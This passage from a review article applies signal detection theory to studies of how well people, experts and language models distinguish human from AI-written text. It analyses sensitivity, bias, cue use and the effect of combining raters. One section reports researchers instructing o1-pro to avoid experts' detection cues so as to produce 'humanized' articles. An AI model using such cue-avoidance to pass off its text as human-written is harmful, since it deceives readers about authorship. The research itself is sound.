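| GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 76–78% |
| GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 71–73% |
| GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 65–66% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 55–56% |

Zhao and colleagues computed d′ separately for each pair and task, so each hit rate and false-alarm rate is based on four judgements. The log-linear correction turns four hits out of four into a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.90, and no false alarms into a false-alarm rate of 0.5/5, or 0.10. The highest possible d′, even for a perfect judge, is therefore 2 × 1.28 = 2.56, or 1.81 in single-text units.

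The correction may also shrink lower values, depending on how Zhao and colleagues applied it. If they corrected every rate, all four values are too low, and the single-text figures should be about 1.11, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.21. But they write that they corrected "extreme" rates. If that means only rates of 0 and 1, the figures hardly change and should be about 1.00, 0.78, 0.53 and 0.18. Both sets assume that all pairs are equally difficult. The share of pairs that people got right is easier to recover, because the average d′ is nearly proportional to how far that share exceeds 50%. The ranges in the last column cover both versions of the correction.

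In pairs of one human answer and one GPT-5 answer, people were right about 65% of the time when they looked for the AI answer and about 55% when they looked for the human one. Both tasks used the same pairs, and finding one answer also identifies the other, so an ideal reader would do equally well at both. The difference shows that the readers are partly at fault.

### How much evidence the answers contained

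Zhao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to pick the human answer in each pair, as a measure of encoding, their term for the information in the texts about their source. The classifier used differences in 12 features, including length, typing errors, redundancy, punctuation and detail. They chose these features from the judges' explanations, so the classifier relied on cues that readers say they use.

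The classifier was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. These forced-choice figures are equivalent to single-text d′ values of about 3.00 and 2.04. They may be slightly optimistic, since Zhao and colleagues mention cross-validation only for tuning the regression and had only 120 pairs for 12 features, but people's results are so much lower that this hardly matters. GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's were, but they still contained far more evidence than people used.

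By a rough calculation, harder texts account for about three quarters of the decline in people's d′ when they looked for the AI text and two fifths when they looked for the human text, with the rest due to the readers. The calculation assumes that if only the texts had changed, people's d′ would have stayed the same fraction of the classifier's. When people looked for the AI text in GPT-4 pairs, their d′ was 32% of the classifier's. At that ratio, it would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.65 with GPT-5, but it fell to 0.54. When they looked for the human text, an unchanged ratio would have taken it from 0.78 to 0.53, but it fell to 0.19. The split is uncertain because the classifier was almost perfect on the GPT-4 pairs. The confidence interval for its accuracy there runs from 95.8% to 100%, so its d′ could be 2.4 or much higher.

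### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how a reader can misjudge a text's source even when the text contains evidence of it. The reader cannot observe the author and has to infer the source from cues. Each cue has a validity (how strongly it is related to the true source) and a utilisation (how strongly it influences the reader's answer).

The lens model equation combines these into a single account of success:

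r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between the reader's judgements and the truth. Rₑ measures how well a linear combination of the cues predicts the truth, and Rₛ measures how well one predicts the reader's judgements. G is the correlation between these two predictions, so it is 1 if the reader weights the cues according to their validity and negative if the reader's weighting tends to favour the wrong answer. The term with C covers any agreement that the measured cues do not explain.

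Suppose Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is 0, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. A reader with a G of 1 then has an r of 0.48, or a d′ of about 1.1. With a G of 0.5, d′ is 0.49, and with a G of −0.5 it is −0.49. A low Rₑ means that the measured cues are weak evidence of whether a text is human or AI. A low Rₛ can mean that the reader is inconsistent or follows cues that the researcher did not measure. A low G means that the reader trusts the wrong cues, as Jakesch and colleagues' participants did.

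Zhao and colleagues measured readout, the extraction of information from the texts, with an alignment index that is closely related to G. They fitted a second regression to predict the judges' choices from the same 12 features. The index is the cosine of the angle between this regression's weights and the classifier's. It is 1 if judges use the features as the classifier does and −1 if they use them in exactly the opposite way.

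| Judges | AI answers by | Alignment, find the AI | Alignment, find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Length explains much of the change in people's alignment. GPT-4's answers were longer than the human ones, and people correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were about as long as the human ones and differed mainly by their denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People made little use of those differences and still gave length substantial weight.

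Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned from older models what AI writing looks like. Their data on chatbot use partly support this. Among participants who looked for the AI answer, those who used chatbots at least a few times a week did not rely on length in this way. They used punctuation and typing errors instead and had higher sensitivity. Among participants who looked for the human answer, chatbot use made no detectable difference. The study did not follow the same people over time, and both the human and AI answers were new in the GPT-5 experiment, so an outdated habit is a plausible but unproven explanation.

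### Explanations that don't match the choices

A judge may weight cues well without being able to describe the weighting. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to describe it meta-readout, and measured it by comparing the features in judges' explanations with the weights that predicted their choices. For people judging GPT-4's answers, the alignment was 0.64 when they looked for the AI and 0.62 when they looked for the human. GPT-5 as a judge scored only 0.30 in both tasks, significantly lower than people who judged the same pairs. It often mentioned the right features but got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, although it tended to choose the more detailed answer as the human one when the regression controlled for the other features.

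This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people evaluate chatbot responses, notes that such a mismatch can also arise when judgements are inconsistent or when the researcher's cues differ from the qualities the judge perceives. Zhao and colleagues measured detail as the proportion of distinct words in an answer that were nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, which may not match how GPT-5's explanations used the word. The human figure also averages about 950 explanations per task, each from a different person. It shows that people as a group cite the cues the group uses, but an individual may have much less insight.

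Altering a cue is a better test of whether it matters. Desai and colleagues found that in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. When they changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. So the dates had almost no influence on the verdicts, even though the model cited them.

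### Language models as judges

GPT-4 did worse than people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Its reported d′ was 0.79 when it had to find the AI answer and −1.11 when it had to find the human one. It also favoured whichever answer came first, with a c of −0.72 in the AI task and −0.37 in the human task. Here, c measures a preference for a position, not for "human" or "AI". These values imply that GPT-4 chose the AI's answer about 65% of the time when asked for the AI and about 72% of the time when asked for the human. It seems to have picked the longer answer in both cases. If the test had included only the AI task, what was mostly a fixed preference would have looked like modest skill.

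GPT-5 had reported d′ values of 2.09 and 2.01, not far below the ceiling of 2.56, while people who judged the same pairs had values of 0.54 and 0.19. GPT-5 chose correctly in roughly 90% of pairs, which corresponds to a single-text d′ of about 1.8, and was almost as accurate as the classifier. The gap between GPT-5 and the human readers is the clearest evidence in the study that the readers were at fault, because GPT-5 received the same stories, answers and instructions as they did and no list of useful features.

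Each model judged only answers from its own generation, so GPT-5 might have succeeded by recognising its own style. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested this more broadly by having 15 models write 1,000 texts each and then judge all the models' texts, along with 1,000 human ones. Four models were significantly better at recognising their own texts than texts by other models of the same generation, and three were significantly worse. Recognising one's own style is therefore not a general advantage, though it could still have helped GPT-5.

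The age of the judge model mattered much more. The table shows how three generations of models judged texts written by the 2026 models, with d′ and c computed from Yuan and colleagues' average error rates.

| Judges released in | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.02 |
| 2024–25 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2026 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 2.91 | 0.35 |

The main change between the first two generations was in the criterion. The oldest models answered "human" to almost everything. The middle generation's c is slightly positive, which indicates a slight bias towards "human", although Yuan and colleagues say that it flagged too many human texts. It flagged 37% of them because it could barely tell them from AI texts. Only the 2026 models had high sensitivity. The averages combine very different models, including one in the middle generation that almost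 always answered "human", so they understate the d′ of individual models.

Judge models from different generations can also interpret the same cue in opposite ways. DeepSeek-V3 took the detail and coherence of a GPT-3.5 text on medical malpractice as signs of a human author. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the same qualities as predictable transitions and a uniform tone, and answered "machine".

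Desai and colleagues found a similar improvement on a sample of 860 documents. Accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o (2024) to 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (2026). Most of Fable 5.2's errors were on texts that a person had conceived and a model had written or revised. It recognised 81% of these.

### Models that hold the evidence and misread it

Researchers can only infer how a human reader uses cues from the reader's answers and explanations. Laubrock studied language models partly because researchers can also examine their internal states. He used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant. The German texts were students' chat messages, parts of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, with AI counterparts for each.

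Laubrock measured the available evidence by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. He then compared the probes with the models' own answers.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Answers after post-training, range of d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

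A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, so the texts were clearly not at fault. The models' internal states preserved much of the evidence in the texts, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

Response bias doesn't explain the failure either, although it was extreme. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore calculated d′ from the relative probability that the model assigned to the words for "AI" and "human", which works like a confidence rating. Several models had negative d′ values, meaning that they assigned "AI" a higher relative probability for human texts than for AI texts, and changing the cut-off could not correct that.

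In an earlier pilot with larger commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 was biased towards answering "human", while GPT-5.4-mini misread the messages. Four models judged the chat messages, and each labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of them, recognised at most 14% of its own. But its confidence ratings had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 (d′ of 0.70 to 1.81), depending on the prompt, so its cut-off was too far towards "human". GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34 (d′ of −1.19 to −0.58), so a different cut-off would not have helped it.

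Laubrock's lens model analysis related the smaller models' answers on the chat messages to 34 properties of the texts. For four post-trained models, G was between −0.49 and −0.61. These models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI, but in these chats the human messages had more adjectives and long words. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, though he could not test this directly.

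Post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), although individual models and texts varied widely. To locate the change, Laubrock transferred internal states between two versions of the same model while they judged textbook summaries. The base version of one model, Apertus, had a d′ of 0.43, and the version after the first stage of post-training had −0.04. Replacing the post-trained version's states for the text with the base version's, halfway through the network, left d′ at −0.11. Replacing its states for the question that followed the text raised d′ to 0.41. From that depth on, the difference lay in how the model used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states for the text also contributed.

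A model can have a negative d′ without having learned the difference between human and AI writing the wrong way round. Laubrock found that a probe trained on the newspaper segments had a d′ of about −0.46 on the chats, because some properties that marked AI writing in the newspaper segments marked human writing in the chats. He then fine-tuned a base model, OLMo 2, on 1,994 news texts with either correct or random labels.

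| Test texts | d′ after random labels | d′ after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook writing but worsened its judgements of chats. Afterwards, its answers to individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe for AI-written news, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. The model was applying a rule that worked for news to chats, where it did not work.

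### Two ways of failing to use the evidence

Zhao and colleagues' participants and Laubrock's models both performed far below what the texts allowed, but their errors differed. People mostly weighted the cues in the right direction, and their d′ stayed above zero, but they relied too much on length and too little on punctuation and typing errors. Several of Laubrock's models weighted the cues in the wrong direction overall. GPT-5's better texts also gave people less evidence to use, whereas the models failed even on textbook summaries that simple classifiers separated almost perfectly.

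Laubrock's study also locates the failure more precisely than Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which someone who never notices punctuation would make the same choices as someone who notices it but considers it irrelevant. Laubrock can show that evidence reached a model's internal states but not its answer. A successful probe does not prove that the model represented who wrote the text, however. He trained the probes with the correct labels, and a classifier using word frequencies did about as well, so the probes may show only that the model had preserved the text's style. His stronger evidence is that transferring states between versions changed the answers.

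Neither study supports a general estimate of how much people miss. Zhao and colleagues used short answers to eight stories, and each participant made a single judgement without practice. Laubrock's models were small, and he notes that larger ones may not have the same problem. The best models in Desai and colleagues' tests read documents far longer than Laubrock's shortened chats and had to set out their evidence, whereas his answered in one word. Both studies do show that a reader's failure on one set of texts is poor evidence that the texts are indistinguishable. The same reader may even do worse after learning cues from another genre or an older model.

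## Comparisons of raters with different expertise

Raters may miss evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote a text because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. Researchers have therefore tested people they call experts, whose performance has ranged from below chance to nearly perfect. The results vary partly because these experts can have different kinds of knowledge, and someone with one kind may lack the others. A surgeon knows the subject of a paper on surgery, a teacher or editor knows how people write, and someone who edits chatbot drafts every day knows how language models write.

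### Knowing the subject

*Can Psychology Students and Researchers Distinguish …?* (2023), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, compares groups with different levels of subject knowledge. ChatGPT wrote a counterpart to each of ten abstracts from leading psychology journals, using prompts that included the original study's methods and results. The participants were 27 undergraduates, 15 postgraduate students and 14 people who had completed a postgraduate degree, all in psychology. Each participant judged five AI abstracts and five human ones.

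The average d′ was 0.11 overall, 0.19 for undergraduates, 0.18 for postgraduate students and −0.10 for the completed researchers. The thesis reports that the researchers were significantly worse than both other groups. However, the test has 557 degrees of freedom for only 56 participants, apparently because it counted each person's d′ ten times, once per abstract. With one value per person, the published means and standard deviations give an F statistic of about 0.6 instead of 5.88, and a p-value of about 0.56. The gap of 0.29 between undergraduates and researchers has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, so the data do not show whether research experience helps, hurts or makes no difference.

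The thesis also misinterprets response bias. Participants answered "AI" in 300 of 663 judgements, so the overall c of 0.12 is a slight lean towards "human", but the thesis reads it as a lean towards "AI". (The total of 663 doesn't match the design, in which 56 people each judged ten abstracts, making 560 judgements.) The criterion values for the three groups are 1.19, 1.01 and 1.11, which cannot average 0.12, so they are almost certainly values of β. The thesis gives the extremes as 0.39 and 2.55. After the log-linear correction, 2.55 is the β of someone who answers "AI" for two of the five AI abstracts and none of the human ones, and 0.39 is its reciprocal. Because d′ is so close to 0, little can be inferred from these values about which way each group leaned.

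Other subject experts have done about as badly, including the spine-surgery reviewers, whose d′ was 0.12. Ramos lists 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons who correctly classified 54% of full-length manuscripts, and 17 medical school admissions readers who correctly classified 56% of personal statements. Assuming no response bias, their d′ values were 0.20 and 0.30. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at judging abstracts.

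Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, had five researchers in healthcare simulation (the use of simulated patients and emergencies for training) each read the introductions of 30 articles. Each introduction was in one of five versions: fully human, lightly edited by ChatGPT, heavily edited by it, written by it from the authors' main points, or written by it from the title alone. The raters picked the right version 19% of the time, which looks like another chance result, since random choice would give 20%.

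But this score penalizes confusing light editing with heavy editing as much as confusing human writing with AI writing. The judgements of the two extreme versions look different.

| | "Fully human" | Some mixture | "Fully AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully AI introductions | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| Fully human introductions | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Treating the three columns as a rating scale gives an AUC of 0.31 and a d′ of −0.69. If the 60 judgements were independent, an AUC this far from 0.5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The raters therefore seem to have perceived a difference and interpreted it backwards, although with only five raters, one or two who did so consistently could have caused most of the effect. The texts contained enough evidence to tell them apart, since the detection program ZeroGPT put the average AI share at 92.5% for the fully AI introductions and 6.5% for the fully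 human ones.

Subject knowledge may help raters when a text contains mistakes that only a specialist would notice. Ramos's review includes a study, with only five readers, in which some AI reports on spinal scans were indistinguishable from human ones, "particularly for non-specialized readers".

### Doctors and literary scholars

In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) compared subject knowledge with skill in analysing texts. For each of 18 German term papers by medical students, they had ChatGPT 3.5 write a paper with the same title and outline. The raters were 22 medical experts, mostly paediatricians and neurologists, and 13 humanities scholars, mostly specialists in literature. Each rater had up to a week to read two pairs of papers and pick the AI paper in each pair.

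The experts judged 48 of 69 pairs correctly (70%, d′ = 0.72). The medical experts were correct on 72% of pairs (d′ = 0.83) and the humanities scholars on 65% (d′ = 0.56). The 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.6 to 1.2, so either group could be considerably better, although Doru and colleagues conclude that accuracy appears not to depend on familiarity with the content. The humanities scholars also all read the same two pairs, so their result may reflect those particular papers.

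Of the 187 reasons the experts gave, only three concerned errors of content, all from medical experts. Both the medical experts and the humanities scholars relied mainly on style and structure, and they associated redundancy, repetition and a lack of coherence with ChatGPT. The medical experts thus made little use of the knowledge that the humanities scholars lacked.

*DEDICAITE*, a preprint that set out to reproduce the 70% result, gave each of 295 university teachers from all faculties one text written by a student or by ChatGPT-4.0. The teachers recognised 58% of the AI texts and 72% of the human ones, which gives an accuracy of about 65%, a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 0.19. They were about as sensitive as Doru and colleagues' experts, and their accuracy was lower only because they judged single texts.

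Waltzer, Cox and colleagues showed 69 high school teachers and 140 students pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. The teachers picked the AI essay 70% of the time (d′ = 0.74) and the students 62% (d′ = 0.43). Neither knowledge of the subject nor experience with ChatGPT predicted accuracy. The teachers' sensitivity was similar to that of Fiedler and Döpke's university lecturers (d′ = 0.53), which suggests that people who regularly read student work have a limited ability to recognise AI texts.

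### What experience changes for teachers

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested 89 trainee teachers in Germany and 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America. Each teacher judged four essays: two by German or Swiss pupils writing in English as a foreign language and two by ChatGPT, with one weak and one good essay from each source. The prompts for the ChatGPT essays included an English test's official descriptions of low and high scores.

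| Teachers | Essays | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Weak | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Trainee | Good | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Trainee | All | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Experienced | Weak | 0.11 | 0.17 | −0.27 | 1.09 |
| Experienced | Good | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Experienced | All | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Overall, the experienced teachers had higher sensitivity than the trainees and a stronger bias towards "human". The difference in sensitivity came from the good essays, where the experienced teachers had a d′ of 0.70, compared with 0.09 for the trainees, and the two groups had about the same criterion. The difference in bias came from the weak essays, where the experienced teachers were no more sensitive than the trainees but had a much higher criterion. They called 51% of the good essays AI and only 14% of the weak ones.

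The experienced teachers seem to have treated poor writing as a sign that a pupil wrote the essay, so 89% of them took the weak AI essay for a pupil's work. That assumption would be sensible if chatbots always wrote well, but half of the AI essays were deliberately weak, so quality did not distinguish AI from pupils.

Fleckenstein and colleagues told the trainees that half the essays were AI-generated, but told the experienced teachers only that some were. Expecting fewer AI essays could have made the experienced teachers more reluctant to answer "AI". However, that expectation alone should have raised their criterion c for good essays too, and their c for good essays was not higher than the trainees'.

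Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude in their abstract that neither group could identify AI texts. This is too pessimistic for the experienced teachers, whose overall d′ has a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48 if their 800 judgements are independent. The researchers tested whether accuracy was below 100%, which shows only that teachers make mistakes. They also swap the experienced teachers' results for good and weak essays in the text, where they report that 47% of the good ones and 64% of the weak ones were classified correctly, the reverse of the figures in their table.

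Experience may not explain the difference, however. The experienced teachers were also native English speakers and read pupils' essays drawn at random from a large collection, whereas the trainees all read the same two pupils' essays. Both groups judged the same two AI essays, so the finding about good AI essays is based on one essay.

According to the Adelaide thesis, the linguists whom Casal and Kessler tested were largely unsuccessful at distinguishing AI writing from human writing, despite their professional skill with language.

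### Editors who work with language models

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports the best individual results. It uses 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications and, for each one, an article of similar length that a language model wrote from the title and subtitle. Raters saw one article at a time without its title, answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision. Each of the five experiments used 60 articles, half of them AI-generated.

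In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o, four people who did not use language models for writing had a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 52%. Their d′ was about 0.1 and their c was −0.11. Five people who often used language models for writing had a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Their d′ was 3.29 and their c was 0.19. Both groups were confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale.

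General writing skill does not explain this gap. Most of the five experts were editors, proofreaders or writers, but three of the four nonexperts had similar jobs. One was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor, copywriter and author. The fourth used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations and did not use them for writing. Four people are too few to be conclusive, but their results suggest that neither writing for a living nor daily chatbot use is enough to identify AI text without close attention to the prose that models produce.

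Only the five experts took part in the other four experiments, in which Russell and colleagues tried to make the AI articles harder to recognise. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. In another, Russell and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro a guidebook of the experts' cues and told it to avoid them. They call the resulting articles "humanized". The table pools the five experts' answers.

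| AI articles by | H | F | d′ | c | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.03 | 3.29 | 0.19 | 60 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.10 | 2.84 | −0.14 | 60 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 0.95 | 0.04 | 3.36 | 0.07 | 60 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 0.79 | 0.03 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 59 of 60 |
| o1-pro, humanised | 0.74 | 0.07 | 2.10 | 0.40 | 60 of 60 |

Paraphrasing had no visible effect. The whole decline on the o1-pro articles, which makes them seem harder, comes from one expert, Annotator 3, who went from recognising 93% of the AI articles to 8%. The other four experts had a pooled d′ of 3.05 in the first three experiments and 3.07 in the last two.

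Annotator 3's d′ fell from 3.51 to 0.75 and c rose from 0.25 to 1.76, but the false-alarm rate stayed at about 2%. As with Jakesch and colleagues' selected profiles, c rose because the AI texts had changed. O1-pro used more contractions and colloquial phrases, which Annotator 3 took as signs of a human author.

The experts mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, especially words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Sentence structure came next (36%), with patterns such as "not only … but also" and lists of three items. Other common cues were flawless grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every speaker sounded like the article. One expert noticed that AI articles reuse names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

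Nonexperts often used the same kinds of cue as experts but misread them. They took any rare or elaborate word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words models use unusually often. Nonexperts also attributed neutral prose to AI and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, although the human articles contained more errors.

Relying on cues learned from one model can mislead a reader about another. Annotator 2 relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude. This annotator made no false alarms in the GPT-4o experiment, but in the Claude experiment made nine on 30 human articles and missed six of Claude's 30. After the log-linear correction, d′ was 3.80 for GPT-4o and 1.31 for Claude. Three other experts who hadn't used Claude each recognised at least 29 of its articles.

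Russell and colleagues also gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and asked it to judge all 300 articles. With the guidebook, the model's hit rate rose from 71% to 76% and its false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its d′ stayed at about 2.1, while c fell from 0.47 to 0.33. The experts' written cues made the model more likely to answer "AI" but no better at distinguishing AI-generated articles from human ones.

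### Language researchers in nine languages

Wang and colleagues also chose raters who knew language models well, because they wanted to find the upper limit of human performance rather than describe typical readers. Their 19 annotators were native speakers of the languages they judged, and all did research on language processing. The six undergraduates among them had spent a year or two studying how to detect AI text.

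In most of the tasks, the annotators saw a human text and an AI text together and picked the human one. For a forced-choice task like this, their average accuracy of 87.6% corresponds to a d′ of 1.63, compared with 2.31 if they had judged single texts without bias. The 1.63 is a rough figure because it averages very different tasks, many of them done by a single annotator. In some tasks the annotators also saw labelled examples beforehand.

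Five annotators correctly judged 99.6% of pairs of Chinese answers to online questions (d′ = 3.75). An undergraduate judging Vietnamese Wikipedia articles was correct on 50.7% of 600 pairs (d′ = 0.02). Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. The newest or largest model was not always the hardest to recognise. One Italian annotator correctly judged 88% of news pairs when the AI text came from Anita, a small model adapted to Italian, and all 300 pairs when it came from GPT-4o.

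Wang and colleagues' annotators noticed that human texts contained more specific names, dates and places, and that AI texts lacked regional and cultural detail.

One of the two tasks with single texts used 900 tweets in four Arabic dialects, of which the annotator classified 50.1% correctly. Because about two thirds of the tweets were AI-generated, this accuracy does not indicate chance performance as it would with equal numbers of AI and human tweets. Averaged over the dialects, the hit rate was 0.43 and the false-alarm rate 0.36, which gives a d′ of 0.18 and a c of 0.27, a lean towards answering "human". This lean was absent for Egyptian tweets (c = −0.05) and strong for Gulf ones (c = 0.73). In the other single-text task, an annotator classified 80% of Russian academic summaries correctly, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.68 if the annotator was unbiased.

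### What combining raters does

The majority vote of Russell and colleagues' five experts was right about 299 of the 300 articles, although the individual experts made between 12 and 64 errors each. Signal detection theory can explain how a group does so much better than its members.

Suppose that n raters each form an impression of a text. Every rater's impressions have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and average d′ higher for AI texts than for human ones. Averaging the n impressions leaves this gap unchanged. If the raters' errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/n, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the group:

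d′ₙ = √n · d′.

Four equally good raters therefore have twice the sensitivity of one. But raters often make the same mistakes, because some human texts look like AI to almost everyone. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors, the variance of the average is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, and

d′ₙ = d′ · √(n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

As n grows, this approaches d′/√ρ, so even an unlimited number of raters would perform only as well as 1/ρ independent raters. The table shows the effect for unbiased raters with a d′ of 1.

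| Raters | d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 69% |
| Five, averaged, independent errors | 2.24 | 87% |
| Five, majority vote, independent errors | 1.87 | 83% |
| Five, averaged, ρ = 0.2 | 1.67 | 80% |
| Unlimited number, averaged, ρ = 0.2 | 2.24 | 87% |

Voting is less effective than averaging because a hesitant "AI" counts as much as a certain one. Graded ratings keep that information.

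The agreement among Jakesch and colleagues' participants indicates how large ρ can be. For unbiased readers with a d′ of zero, kappa equals (2/π) · arcsin ρ, so the participants' kappa of 0.067 implies a ρ of about 0.1. At that correlation, an unlimited crowd of such readers would be worth about ten independent ones. The crowd would still have a d′ of zero, because combining raters only multiplies the sensitivity they already have. If raters mistake signs of AI writing for signs of human writing and vice versa, their d′ is negative, and combining their judgments makes the group more reliably wrong.

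Adding weak raters can also lower a group's sensitivity. Averaging the ratings of one rater who has a d′ of 2 with those of four who guess gives a group d′ of 0.89. Weighting each rater in proportion to their d′ raises the group's d′ to the square root of the sum of the squared individual values, which is 2 in this case. This requires knowing in advance how good each rater is.

Russell and colleagues' experts seem to have made largely independent errors. Given each expert's error rates in each experiment, independent errors would lead to about 1.3 wrong majority votes in 300, and there was one. That fits the finding that the experts relied on different cues, although one wrong vote is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The independence of their errors also explains why Annotator 3's failure had so little effect on the majority vote, since at least three of the other four experts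 were nearly always right.

The majority's d′ is about 5 after the log-linear correction, but this estimate is imprecise because zero false alarms among 150 human articles is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

### Selection, text length and the age of the models

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study were the best of the frequent ChatGPT users, chosen partly for their scores on the articles in the first experiment. The recruitment described in the appendix therefore does not support the broad claim suggested by the paper's title, that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are generally excellent detectors. After one of the original five raters did extremely well, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people who edited AI text and had a professional background in writing or editing. These ten first judged five articles that most of the original raters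 had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, and four of these five reached the required 90%.

Selection cannot explain most of their success, though. Guessing would almost never produce a score of 90% on 60 articles, and their pooled d′ was still 2.60 in the four later experiments, which were not used to select them. Even if the six recruits who failed were no better than the nonexperts, the ten recruits would average a d′ of about 1.1. This estimate is probably too low, because the entry test was so short and difficult that someone able to get 80% of such articles right would fail it about a quarter of the time.

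It is less clear whether using language models caused the skill. No one randomly assigned people to edit AI text for a year, and those who choose such work may already notice more about prose. Doru and colleagues and Waltzer and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience with ChatGPT, but their measures of experience were much broader. In the summer of 2023, only seven of Doru and colleagues' 35 experts said they had real experience with it, and trying a chatbot is very different from editing its drafts every week. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but not the human ones.

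Text length also matters. Russell and colleagues' articles averaged between 625 and 816 words, about 14 times as long as Chein and colleagues' news items. If every stretch of text added independent evidence and readers used it equally well, this difference would multiply d′ by 3.7 and raise Chein and colleagues' average from 0.40 to 1.5. But length alone is not enough. The nonexperts read the same long articles as the experts and had a d′ of about 0.1, and the oral surgeons in Ramos's review were right only 54% of the time about manuscripts of around 2,500 words. Expertise alone may not be enough either, since Wang and colleagues' annotator had a d′ of only 0.18 for Arabic tweets. Russell and colleagues' experts probably did so well because they knew what to look for and the articles were long enough to contain it.

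Experts and nonexperts judged the same articles, so the age of the models cannot explain the gap between them. The Adelaide participants and Doru and colleagues' experts also had difficulty with text from older models. But the models that Russell and colleagues used date from 2024, and their experts had had up to two years to learn ChatGPT's writing patterns. Newer models may have different patterns. Four experts coped with o1-pro's articles as soon as the model appeared. The fifth missed nearly all of them but still judged human articles almost perfectly, so a check that used only human texts would not have revealed the problem.

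## Experiments with training and feedback

Russell and colleagues' experts may not have gained their skill from editing AI text, but researchers can train some readers and not others to test directly whether people can learn that skill.

Readers may catch more AI texts after training even if their sensitivity has not improved. A course that only convinces them that AI text is everywhere will have this effect by shifting their criterion, which makes them more willing to label any text as AI. Training can also change calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Readers whose d′ stays at zero still benefit from learning that they have been guessing.

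### Short training for GPT-3 text

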